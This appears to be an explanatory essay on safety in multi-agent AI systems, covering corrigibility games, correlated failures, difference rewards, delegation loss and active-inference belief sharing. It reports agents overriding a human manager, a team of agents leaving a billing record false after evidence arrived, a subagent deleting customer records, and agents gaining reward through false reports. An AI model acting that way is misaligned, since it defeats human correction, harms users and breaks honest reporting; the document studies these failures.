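| Sepsis | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

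In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared with the new model. Single agents hardly changed, so the model seems to have fixed something specific to teams. In the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. Better models may therefore close the gap, but a company can't assume they will do so for its own task.

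The effect also depends on who made the model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no general gap between teams and single agents, because its single agents already scored low on ethics. Teams of GPT-5-mini often couldn't format their emails correctly and did worse than single agents on business. Across 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various reporting lines, the results depended mostly on how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics, and little on the shape of the team.

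One could read these experiments as refuting the first premise rather than the second. The single agent behaved well when it had the whole task, but an agent that only has to project a bank's revenue may never have had acceptable goals in that role. This reading is fair, but it makes the argument much less useful, because to establish the first premise a company would have to test each agent in its role and alongside the other agents, which is nearly the same as testing the team.

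### An effect that was hard to produce

*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes an independent attempt to get honest agents to produce a dishonest company. Five agents, responsible for operations, finance, customers, engineering and risk, ran a simulated service firm during an outage at an important customer. The firm owed the customer a credit if the outage lasted past a certain time.

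Each agent described the problem in terms of its own job. Finance mentioned "release timing" but not the decision to hold back an approval, which had contributed to the outage. Engineering worked from finance's note and left out the hold entirely, and operations worked from engineering's note. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence about what had happened, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the record. The billing system ended up with the clock stopped, as though the firm owed nothing. A single agent given the same scenario did not drift in this way.

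Several earlier scenarios had produced no drift. The agents stayed cautious when the test was in effect whether they would lie about a cause. They also kept to the truth when the serious evidence was plain from the start, or when their instructions told them to read carefully and revise old explanations. Nor did they drift when they all shared one lasting document, because they then behaved like a group editing a single note.

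The experimenter kept changing the scenario until something went wrong, so the result shows that such drift is possible but not that it's common. The post doesn't include the number of runs that drifted. The scenarios that didn't produce drift may be more useful. They suggest that a company could prevent some drift by giving all its agents the same record from the beginning, but giving them the facts in the fifth round was too late.

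### One agent and an off switch

An agent is corrigible if it is disposed to let authorised people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. Designers can try to build this disposition into an agent's goals, but some argue that an agent will accept correction without any special design if it wants what people want and is unsure what that is.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, makes this argument with one robot and one human. The robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide whether the action goes ahead. Both gain or lose the same amount, but only the human knows how much the action is worth.

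Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6. Acting is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an informed human will allow the action when it is worth +4 and switch the robot off when it is worth −6. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 on average, so the robot prefers to leave the decision to the human.

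This depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it knew that the action was worth +4, it would get 4 whether it acted or waited, so it would have no reason to ask. This also depends on the human's competence. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 2 − 5*e*, so the robot does better by switching itself off once the human is wrong more than 40% of the time. If the action were worth +6 or −4 instead, acting would be worth 1 and waiting 3 − 5*e*. The limit would still be 40%, but beyond it the robot would act without asking.

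*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Two agents and one human

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) asks whether a group of corrigible agents is corrigible. Each agent has its own action and chooses whether to take it, wait for the human, or switch itself off. The agents choose at the same time, without communicating. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may have different beliefs about what it will be, and they know each other's beliefs.

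The human knows the true value of every option but sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. The probability that she approves an action worth *u* is

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*/β))

where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 1, she wrongly approves an action worth −1 about 27% of the time and one worth −3 about 5% of the time. When she has more than two options, she likewise tends to pick the better ones.

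Suppose an agent's belief about the value of its action is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a lone agent prefers to wait exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. If σ and β are both 1, the agent prefers to wait when the action's expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range the agent is confident enough to act without asking, and below it the agent switches itself off.

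An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others had switched off. The group definition uses the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by any other option. Agrawal and colleagues consider only equilibria in which no agent chooses at random.

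In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so together they are worth 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. The first number in each cell below is what agent 1 expects, and the second is what agent 2 expects.

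| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own. If agent 2 has switched off, agent 1 expects a payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, and the same holds for agent 2 if agent 1 has switched off. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Once it launches, agent 2 can raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Neither can now gain by going back to waiting, so both override the manager. Both also expect a lower payoff than if they had both waited.

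Both agents want the firm to make money, but each thinks the other's campaign will lose money. If agent 1 waits, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, so agent 1 launches its own to prevent that.

### When corrigible agents stay corrigible together

Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the agents' effects simply add together, a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each member is individually corrigible. If the campaigns had separate budgets and customers, for example, running both would be worth *u*₁ + *u*₂. Whatever agent 2 did would then add the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so it couldn't change which option was best.

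When the agents' effects aren't additive, the decision to wait depends on an agent's marginal contribution, the difference its action makes once the other agent has acted. Agrawal and colleagues show that while agent 2 acts, agent 1 will wait only if its belief about this difference meets the condition for a lone agent. In the example, agent 1's marginal contribution is 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂. Agent 1 doesn't wait, because it expects this to be 0.384 and the limit is 0.16. The limit is this low because taking part of a shared budget makes the outcome less uncertain as well as changing its value.

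They call the result for additive effects "knife-edge", because even a small departure from additivity breaks it. Suppose two campaigns reinforce each other slightly, so that running both is worth an extra 0.15. An agent that expects its own campaign to be worth 0.4 would wait if it were alone, but when the other agent acts, its marginal contribution rises to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. One such case is enough to break a guarantee that covers all agents. An agent that expected 0.1 would still wait, because its marginal contribution would be only 0.25. In this example, only agents with expectations between 0.35 and 0.5 stop waiting when the other acts, so a small interaction need not change what a particular pair does.

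This result also depends on the manager making mistakes. If she always picked the best option, neither agent could lose by waiting, since waiting only adds to her options. Agent 1 would have no reason to expect her to run agent 2's bad campaign, and the group would be corrigible however the effects combined. But in the example she has a more than one-in-four chance of approving a campaign worth −1, and someone who supervises hundreds of agents might make such mistakes at least as often.

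An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example in which talking could help. Two nations have AI systems that detect a threat to undersea cables, and each system can act or wait for its government. If both wait, each gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing the same as the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A credible promise to wait might be enough to get both to wait. In the advertising example, the promise would have to be binding, because agent 1 would still gain by launching after agent 2 had promised to wait.

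Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already studied a similar problem and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their games, two agents can each take one of two actions or ask a human to choose. Their definition is stricter, since a game counts as corrigible only if its single equilibrium is for both agents to ask. They found combinations of uncertainty and human reliability that meet this definition, and they suggest designing systems to stay within those limits.

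Dable-Heath and colleagues found that when neither agent's best action depended on the other's, a more reliable human made both agents more willing to ask. But when the agents thought they might be in a game like rock–paper–scissors, where the best move depends on the opponent's, an agent sometimes became less willing to ask as the human became more reliable. The researchers also studied an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. This agent asks for help if it is unsure about the relevant payoffs and trusts the human completely, but it never strictly prefers to ask if it thinks the human chooses at random.

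The two papers are compatible. Dable-Heath and colleagues show that designers can make some pairs of agents corrigible, and Agrawal and colleagues show that making each agent corrigible is not enough to do so. Both papers are about ideal agents that calculate their best choice. A language-model agent may wait because training taught it to, even when the calculation favours acting, or may act when the calculation favours waiting.

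### Copies that fail together

A group can also be less safe than its members because they all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignoring an order to stop. If their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one ignores the order, but almost no chance that more than a handful do, and people can deal with a handful. If the agents are copies that all respond to the order in the same way, there is a 99.9% chance that every agent stops and a 0.1% chance that none does. In both cases, one agent ignores the order on average, so tests on single agents would give the same result.

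Correlated failure also weakens reviews. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes to a program. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same change only 0.1% of the time. If they judge identically in half the cases and independently in the rest, all three will miss it about 5% of the time, and adding a hundred more reviewers of the same kind will hardly help. Real copies probably fall somewhere between independent and identical judgment, like the agents in Anthropic's experiment that often, but not always, chose the same name for their work.

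Copies can also change one another's views. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of agents that all run on one model and each support one of two opinions. A group that settled on one opinion when it started evenly split could settle on the other if enough agents supported that one at the start. An agent's usual preference therefore doesn't determine what a group of its copies will support. The switch happened only with some models and some pairs of opinions. "Misalignment" here means only that the group departed from its usual choice, which needn't have been the better one.

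### When safe members may be enough

Someone could reject the second premise and still think that making each agent safe is the most important step, and there is some evidence for this. When Shen and colleagues told a few agents in a consultancy to ignore ethics, the ethics score fell without a matching gain for the business. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, where effects add up, the group is corrigible only if each agent is.

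A group can sometimes be safe even if its members would not be safe alone. Suppose two advertising campaigns compete for the same customers, so running both is worth 0.2 less than the sum of their separate values. An agent acting alone that expects its campaign to be worth 0.6 is too confident to wait. But if the other campaign is already running, its campaign adds only 0.4, so the agent waits. Still, few people would want to rely on an agent whose good behaviour depends on what another agent is doing.

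Safe members might also be enough under the right conditions. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies settings where earlier work found that teams behaved differently from single agents. It concludes that a team can behave like an aligned single agent if its members know the whole system's safety goals and have the authority to pursue them. This fits Shen and colleagues' transcripts, in which the agent that projected the bank's revenue didn't have the ethical goal in view and the agents that objected had no power to stop the proposal.

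These conditions would help less with the other problems. Agents that know the group's goals can still produce contradictory majorities, so one of them may need to judge the whole case. And each advertising agent overrides the manager by using its authority to act. An agent that can stop other agents' work is useful, but it becomes dangerous if it can also prevent people from stopping its own work.

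Knowing that something is wrong doesn't guarantee that a team will recover, either. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) put a misaligned agent into teams of four playing a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together against the clock. In 720 rounds, the other agents nearly always identified the misaligned agent eventually, but the team recovered only when an agent named it and explained what had gone wrong in the same message. Instructing agents to say who was responsible helped in the hardest case, but it reduced performance by 37.5% in teams without a misaligned agent.

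## Writing one objective for many agents

AI agents can't know what their whole group is for until someone writes it down in a form that each of them can act on. A group objective is the function or instruction that designers use to score or direct the group as a whole. The two main ways to pass it on are to train the agents with rewards calculated from it and to give it in words to an orchestrator, which then writes the other agents' instructions.

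### Giving everyone the same score

The simplest reward gives every agent the group's score, so no agent can gain by making the group do worse. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls such a reward "factored", meaning that the whole system benefits whenever the reward rises. But an agent learns little about its own work from a shared score, just as an employee learns little about her own performance from the company's share price.

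Suppose 100 agents each add points to a shared score, and each agent's points vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 1. One agent tests a method that would add one more point per round on average. If it could see its own points, about 8 rounds with each method would show the difference fairly clearly. But if it sees only the shared score, it needs about 800 rounds with each method, because the combined variation of all 100 agents gives that score a standard deviation of 10. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the number of agents.

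### The difference reward

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution removes most of this noise, but someone has to define what counts as a contribution. Suppose three agents can visit sites A, B and C, and the group gets 10 points for each site that at least one agent visits. Agents 1 and 2 are at A and agent 3 is at B, so the group's score, *G*, is 20. If each agent got 10 points just for being at a site, none of them would have a reason to go to C.

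The usual solution is the difference reward, which *The Trace Is the State* (2026) traces to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. It is the group's score minus the score the group would have had without the agent:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ)

Here *z* is what all the agents do, and *z*₋ᵢ leaves out agent *i*. Without agent 1, agent 2 would still cover A, so *D*₁ = 20 − 20 = 0. Without agent 3, nobody would cover B, so *D*₃ = 20 − 10 = 10. If agent 1 moves to C, the group's score rises to 30 while the score without agent 1 stays at 20, so *D*₁ rises to 10. This reward used to be called the wonderful life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

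Agent 1's reward and the group's score both rose by 10, and they always change together in this way. Suppose agent *i* changes its move, the others do what they did before, and the group's score goes from *G* to *G′*. The score without agent *i* doesn't depend on what agent *i* does, so it stays the same and cancels out:

*D′*ᵢ − *D*ᵢ = (*G′* − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ)) − (*G* − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ)) = *G′* − *G*

*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* defines an agent's difference reward as the group's score minus any term that doesn't depend on the agent's own move. Any move that raises the agent's reward therefore raises the group's score by the same amount. Instead of subtracting the score the group would get without the agent, a designer could subtract a term based on the agent's average behaviour, which *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* describes.

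The subtraction also removes much of the noise. If agent 3 had broken down at the start, the shared score would have fallen from 20 to 10, and agents 1 and 2 would have lost half their reward even though their own actions hadn't changed. Their difference rewards would have stayed at 0, because the loss appears in both terms. In the example with 100 agents, each agent's difference reward equals its own points, so 8 rounds are enough again.

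*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports a test in which agents choose a night to visit a bar that is pleasant only when few others come. In one version, agents rewarded with the shared score took 1,250 weeks to reach the best arrangement, about five times as long as agents with a difference reward. With a more conventional reward, the group's score got worse over time.

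The difference reward has limits as well. The rewards needn't add up to the group's score, so they would be a poor way to share out money. Before agent 1 moves, they total only 10, because A would stay covered if either agent there left. The proof also covers only one agent's move at a time. If agents 1 and 2 both leave for C, they uncover A and the score stays at 20. The reward also wouldn't help the two colleagues who are both using an old program, since neither gains by switching alone.

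Agents that can talk to each other create a further problem, because the proof assumes that the other agents' moves stay the same. Suppose agent 1 stays at A and persuades agent 2 to go home. The group's score is still 20, but A would now be uncovered without agent 1, so *D*₁ rises from 0 to 10. To prevent agent 1 from gaining this way, a designer has to compare the result with a run in which agent 1 never took part. Agent 2 would have stayed at A in that run, so agent 1 would gain nothing by persuading it to leave.

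None of this helps if the objective itself is wrong. In one run of the bar problem, agents with a difference reward found the highest-scoring arrangement, which put six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 together on the seventh. If the agents had been people, most of them would have had a terrible evening. Or suppose the group's score rises by 10 for each site that an agent *reports* covering. An agent that reports site C without going there raises both its own reward and the group's score by 10. With a difference reward, one agent among 100 could learn within a few rounds that false reports raise its reward, which might take hundreds of rounds with a shared score.

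### Credit in teams of language models

To calculate a difference reward, a designer needs to know how the group would have done without the agent. This is easy with three sites, but a team of language models may need to do the whole task again.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tried this with pairs of agents that solve mathematical problems. A Thinker writes out reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. Under a shared reward, the Thinker gets full credit whenever the answer is right, even if its reasoning was useless. The Solver therefore also answers without the Thinker's reasoning, and the Thinker gets credit only for the difference its reasoning makes. If the Solver is right either way, the Thinker gets nothing, and if the Solver is right only when it works alone, the Thinker loses credit. The Solver's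 own contribution can't be measured this way, because without the Solver there is no answer to mark.

On a standard set of 500 problems, pairs trained with this method scored only 1 to 2.2 percentage points higher than pairs trained with a shared reward, for all four models in the main comparison. On a set of competition problems, three of the pairs gained 10 or 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5, but each problem counts for 2.5 points, so these changes reflect only four to six problems. With a different training algorithm, one model did worse on the 500 problems than it had with a shared reward. Li and colleagues also gave their method extra computing that the shared-reward pairs didn't get.

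They also tried letting the two agents grade themselves and each other. An outside check of the answer still determined most of the reward, so the agents couldn't earn a high reward by praising each other for a wrong answer.

Other methods are designed to make the comparison with less computation. *COSAC* (2026) estimates credit from runs the team has already completed, and includes an agent's effect on the agents that act after it. Including that effect matters for the agent that persuades another to go home, because most of its contribution appears in the other agent's behaviour.

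### Following an instruction down the chain

Most people who use agents give them a goal by typing a sentence, not by setting a reward. Suppose the owner of a small shop tells an orchestrator, "Get our customer list ready for the Christmas mailing, and be careful with people who have complained." She plans to write to those people herself but doesn't say so because it seems obvious to her.

The orchestrator takes "be careful" to mean that these customers shouldn't get the mailing. It tells a subagent, "Remove everyone with a complaint from the customer list." The subagent knows nothing about a mailing, so it deletes their records from the shop's database. It reports that it has removed 212 customers, and the orchestrator tells the owner that her list is ready. Every agent did what it was told, but the owner has lost the records of the customers she was most worried about.

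*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls this agency loss and distinguishes it from ordinary error because the delegation itself contributes to the failure. One cause it describes is that an agent's general assumptions override something that matters to a particular user.

A subagent often can't notice such a mistake. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents translate mathematics into code that a computer can check, a subagent can't see the orchestrator's conversation, only the instructions, notes and files the orchestrator gives it. These can include a list of statements already known to be false, so that the subagent doesn't waste time trying to prove them, but the orchestrator has to think to attach it. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that the arrangement relies on the orchestrator's wording, because no fixed form defines the task. Even a form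 might not have saved the customer records, since the orchestrator could have filled in every field correctly and still written "remove everyone with a complaint".

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured how much accuracy is lost when one agent delegates to another. They asked four language models from 2025 to look up simple facts, such as the release years of books or the growth rates of countries. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator had to send each item to a subagent that ran on the same model and could search. For facts from before the models' training ended, both arrangements got 77% right on average. For newer facts, the single agents got 75% right and the orchestrated teams got 66%.

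The orchestrators tended to add details to the request, which helped when they recognised the item and hurt when they didn't. One request included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of that name. The subagent correctly answered 2015, but that was the wrong answer to the original question. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for new ones.

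The first step caused some of the errors, because the requests listed titles without always making clear that they were books. But single agents received the same requests, and GPT-5 got 91% of the new books right when it did the searching itself, compared with 60% when it had to delegate. When a search for a song turns up a novel, a single agent can change its mind about what the title refers to, but a subagent told to find a song may not. In another case, GPT-5 told its subagent to look for a film called *The Calamity Club*. The subagent came across the correct 2026 novel three times but still guessed 1913.

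Information also got lost on the way from the subagents back to the orchestrator. When a website refused access, single agents still answered correctly about 73% of the time and the orchestrated teams 54%. The orchestrator saw only the subagent's final answer, so it might send another subagent to the same blocked page. Telling subagents to report such failures helped only a little. Sometimes the orchestrator rejected a subagent's correct answer and relied on its own memory instead.

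The smallest of the four models did better in six of eight comparisons when it had to delegate, so these results don't show that delegation always loses information. Looking up five books is also a job that one agent can easily do alone, whereas a longer job may leave no alternative to delegating.

Like goal drift, these losses should build up over a long chain of handovers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this by assuming that each handover loses 3% of what the person intended, so that five lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. Real losses may vary more between handovers, since the one that turned the novel into a song lost everything and many others probably lose nothing.

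### What a handover should contain

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose that an agent giving work to another should specify the receiving agent's role, the resources it may use, how often it must report, and what proof of ability it must have. They think the delegating agent should also specify who monitors the work, which private data the receiving agent may see, and whether that agent may set its own subgoals or must follow the instructions exactly.

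The shop owner's orchestrator could have told its subagent to prepare the mailing list from a copy of the database, leave the original unchanged, and show the owner the names it had left out. The orchestrator would still have misunderstood what she meant by "be careful", but she could have corrected the mistake in a minute. Limits on a subagent's authority therefore help even when the orchestrator has misunderstood the goal.

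Tomašev and colleagues also propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent hands over a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective or would take too much work to check, the agent keeps splitting the task until someone can check each piece. This suits a program with automatic tests. But a check of the subagent's work against its instructions would have accepted 2015 as the song's release year, so someone also has to check the instructions against the original request. Each split also gives agents another chance to drop requirements that don't belong to any single piece, as the managers did in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

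Another proposal is for agents to question their instructions more. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, meaning the range of orders people carry out without thinking. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding can pass through the whole chain unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when an instruction seems harmless but is ambiguous. The subagent in the shop might have asked whether "remove" meant "delete". But if a hundred subagents all ask questions, answering them may take the owner as much work as preparing the list herself. The framework is untested, so how often agents should ask is an open question.

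### An orchestrator or a group of equals

An orchestrator can pass the objective down to the other agents, or all the agents can receive it and work out between themselves who does what. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared the two approaches. It covers 180 combinations of model, team design and task on four benchmarks, and another 80 on two sets of programming and command-line tasks. Single agents and teams had the same computing budget. The table shows the average share of tasks that each arrangement completed.

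| Task | One agent | Orchestrator | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

The kind of task mattered far more than whether there was an orchestrator. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read the news about a merger while another reads the official filings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. An orchestrator there might assign one agent to look up a recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to make the object, even though only the third job was necessary.

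Orchestrators did help keep information from getting lost. The rate at which agents overlooked something already established was 8.3% with an orchestrator, 11.2% when they worked as equals, and 24.1% when they worked separately and their results were simply combined. This may seem to contradict the study of book titles. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues' orchestrators checked their subagents' reasoning, while those in Stojanovska and colleagues' study saw only the final answers.

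The study also reports that mistakes multiply 17.2 times when agents work separately and 4.4 times with an orchestrator. These figures are log-based estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Their best-supported finding is that extra agents rarely help once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks, though office work is a mild exception. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will pass that level on more tasks. The two programming sets had only 20 tasks for each combination, so small differences there mean little. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) looked at designs between the two approaches. Some of these did best in several settings, but a design at or near one of the extremes did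 better in others.

Both studies measure whether agents get the right answer, but not whether they keep to what a person wanted but didn't say. An orchestrator has an advantage here because its instructions are in one place, where a person can read and change them. However, this also means a single misreading can reach every subagent.

### Whose objective it is

A difference reward starts from a given score, and a good handover starts from a given request. Both take for granted that one person or body decides what the group is for. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, divide delegation into four cases, with the number of humans first and the number of AI systems second:

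- **Single/single:** a traveller has one booking agent.
- **Single/multi:** a shop owner has an orchestrator and its subagents.
- **Multi/single:** a family shares one assistant.
- **Multi/multi:** several companies have agents that bargain with one another.

In each case, they distinguish between understanding AI systems, instructing them and controlling them. A company can count as a single human here only if it has a way to decide what it wants. If its sales and research departments give the same agents different orders, it is more like the family.

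When there are several principals, somebody has to combine their wishes into one objective. Adding up the values they assign to each outcome can go wrong. Suppose only two agents are available for sites A, B and C. The sales department needs A and B, the research department needs C, and each site is worth 10 to the department that needs it. Covering A and B gives a total of 20, and so does covering A and C, so the sum doesn't distinguish between giving sales everything and giving each department something. If sales claims that its sites are worth 11 each, the total is 22 for A and B but 21 for A and C, and research gets nothing. A difference reward based on this sum would then send both agents to the sales department's sites.

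The designer could instead maximise the score of whichever department does worse. One agent would then go to C even if sales exaggerated. But someone still has to choose between these rules, and that choice determines what each department gets. The payments in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule would discourage exaggeration, though few families would want their members to charge each other for using an assistant. Active inference, which represents preferences as expectations, would also leave open whose preferences to include.

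Objectives written in words have the same problem, since an orchestrator with orders from two managers has to decide which to follow. Recent writing on agents tends to mention this problem but not measure it. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, list "authority confusion" as a problem of hierarchical groups, and warn that after an accident nobody may be able to tell which principal was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents have no hidden agenda against their users, but expect this to change when agents act for different people and don't know one another's aims.

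Anthropic's experiment with three agents on one piece of software comes closer to a test. Anthropic wrote all three instructions, but the agents were like colleagues working for three different people. They could not find out whose request took priority, so some fought and others held a contest. If the three people had worked for one company, a manager could have ranked their requests before the agents started, but separate companies have no shared manager to do this.

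Separate companies also can't use the simplest protection against misunderstandings, which is to pass on the principal's original words. If the shop owner's orchestrator had sent her whole sentence to its subagent, the subagent would at least have known about the mailing. But if she asks her agent to buy paper for up to £500, and it forwards that sentence to a supplier's agent, the supplier will know her limit and will probably charge her £500.

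## Goals as shared expectations: the active-inference proposal

In active inference, the theory behind Friston's idea of shared intelligence, an agent's goals are expectations about what it will observe, and it acts to make them come true. A designer can therefore give agents expectations instead of scoring them on what they achieve. Similarly, your body "expects" a temperature of about 37°C, and when you get colder, you shiver or put on a jumper.

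An active-inference agent has a generative model, a set of probabilities that describe how its observations come about. For example, a robot looking for lost keys can't directly observe where they are, only whether its camera shows them. Its model contains the probability that the keys are in each room and the probability that it would see them if it looked there. After each look, the robot updates its beliefs, meaning only the probabilities it assigns to the rooms, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence.

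Exact updating takes too much computation in large problems, so agents usually approximate it by minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

*F* = KL[*Q*(*s*) ‖ *P*(*s*)] − E[ln *P*(*o* | *s*)]

The first term, complexity, measures how far the new beliefs *Q* about the hidden state *s* differ from the old beliefs *P*. The second, accuracy, measures how well the new beliefs explain the observation *o*. An agent that minimises *F* changes its beliefs only as far as the evidence justifies.

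The robot's goal is a separate set of probabilities that describes which observations it prefers. If a designer gives "the camera shows the keys" a preferred probability of 0.9, the robot will seek that observation even when it predicts only a 30% chance of it. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes this replacement of a neutral prediction with a preferred one as the central modelling step of active inference.

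### Choosing between two rooms

The agent favours the action with the lowest expected free energy:

*G* = −(expected information gain) − (expected log-preference)

Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn from what it observes. Log-preference is the logarithm of an observation's preferred probability, so it is close to zero for an observation the agent strongly prefers and very negative for one it doesn't.

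Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the keys are in the cellar and a 30% chance that they are in the kitchen. The kitchen is well lit, so the robot would certainly see the keys if they were there. The cellar is dark, so the robot would see them only half the time if they were there. The log-preference is ln 0.9 = −0.11 for seeing the keys and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for not seeing them.

If the robot looks in the cellar, its chance of seeing the keys is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the expected log-preference is 0.35 × (−0.11) + 0.65 × (−2.30) = −1.53. If it looks in the kitchen, the chance is only 0.30 and the expected log-preference is −1.64, so the cellar scores higher on preference alone.

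But a look in the kitchen would settle where the keys are, whether or not the robot saw them. An unsuccessful look in the cellar would leave it with a 54% belief that they were there after all, which is little better than a coin toss. The kitchen therefore offers much more information:

| Action | Information gain | Expected log-preference | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look in the kitchen | 0.61 | −1.64 | 1.03 |
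| Look in the cellar | 0.16 | −1.53 | 1.37 |

So the robot goes to the kitchen first, although it is slightly more likely to see the keys in the cellar. In many versions the choice is partly random, and a parameter γ determines how strongly the agent favours the lower score. With γ = 10, this robot would choose the kitchen about 97% of the time.

### When agents share their beliefs

Now suppose a second robot has looked quickly round the kitchen and reports that it didn't see the keys. If they had been there, it would have had a 75% chance of spotting them. The first robot's belief that the keys are in the cellar rises from 70% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 90%. Its *G* is now 1.77 for the kitchen and 1.25 for the cellar, so it goes to the cellar, although nobody has given it an order or changed its goal.

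*Federated inference and belief sharing* describes a similar arrangement with three agents, which resemble birds watching for a predator. Each sees about a third of the horizon and hears the others report where something is and whether it looks friendly. These agents report their conclusions, whereas the second robot reported what it had seen.

The difference matters when agents start from the same assumptions. Suppose the second robot also began with a 70% belief in the cellar, then looked round the kitchen and reported a 90% belief in the cellar. If the first robot treats this report as fresh evidence, its belief rises to 96%, because it has counted the original 70% twice. Two robots that keep swapping conclusions this way can go from 70% to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9% in three rounds without looking anywhere.

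In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) produced this echo chamber in a simulation of agents searching a network of locations for an object. Two agents that couldn't move or gather new evidence became more and more confident in their initial guess. In another run, four agents began with a strong false belief about one location. All four eventually went there and mostly saw nothing, but each kept the belief because the others' reports outweighed its own observations.

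In the cases that Çatal and colleagues had set up to go wrong, both problems disappeared when the agents shared their evidence instead of their conclusions. Over all starting positions, however, agents that shared evidence found the object about as often as agents that shared conclusions, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate.

It also treats the agents as independent observers. If two robots have the same camera fault, the second robot's report adds nothing, yet the first robot gives it full weight. The Hugging Face attackers would have had the same problem, because they got their idea of the scorer from the same paper.

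### Expecting what the group will do

Agents that agree on where the keys are can still get in each other's way if they don't have compatible expectations about who will do what. In *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024) call such joint expectations shared protentions. "Protention" is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's word for the implicit anticipation of what is about to happen, such as the next note of a tune you are listening to. Two people carrying a sofa through a doorway share a protention if both anticipate turning left, even if they have never discussed it. People can also pass on such anticipations through their surroundings, as when those who cut across a park wear a path that guides the next walker.

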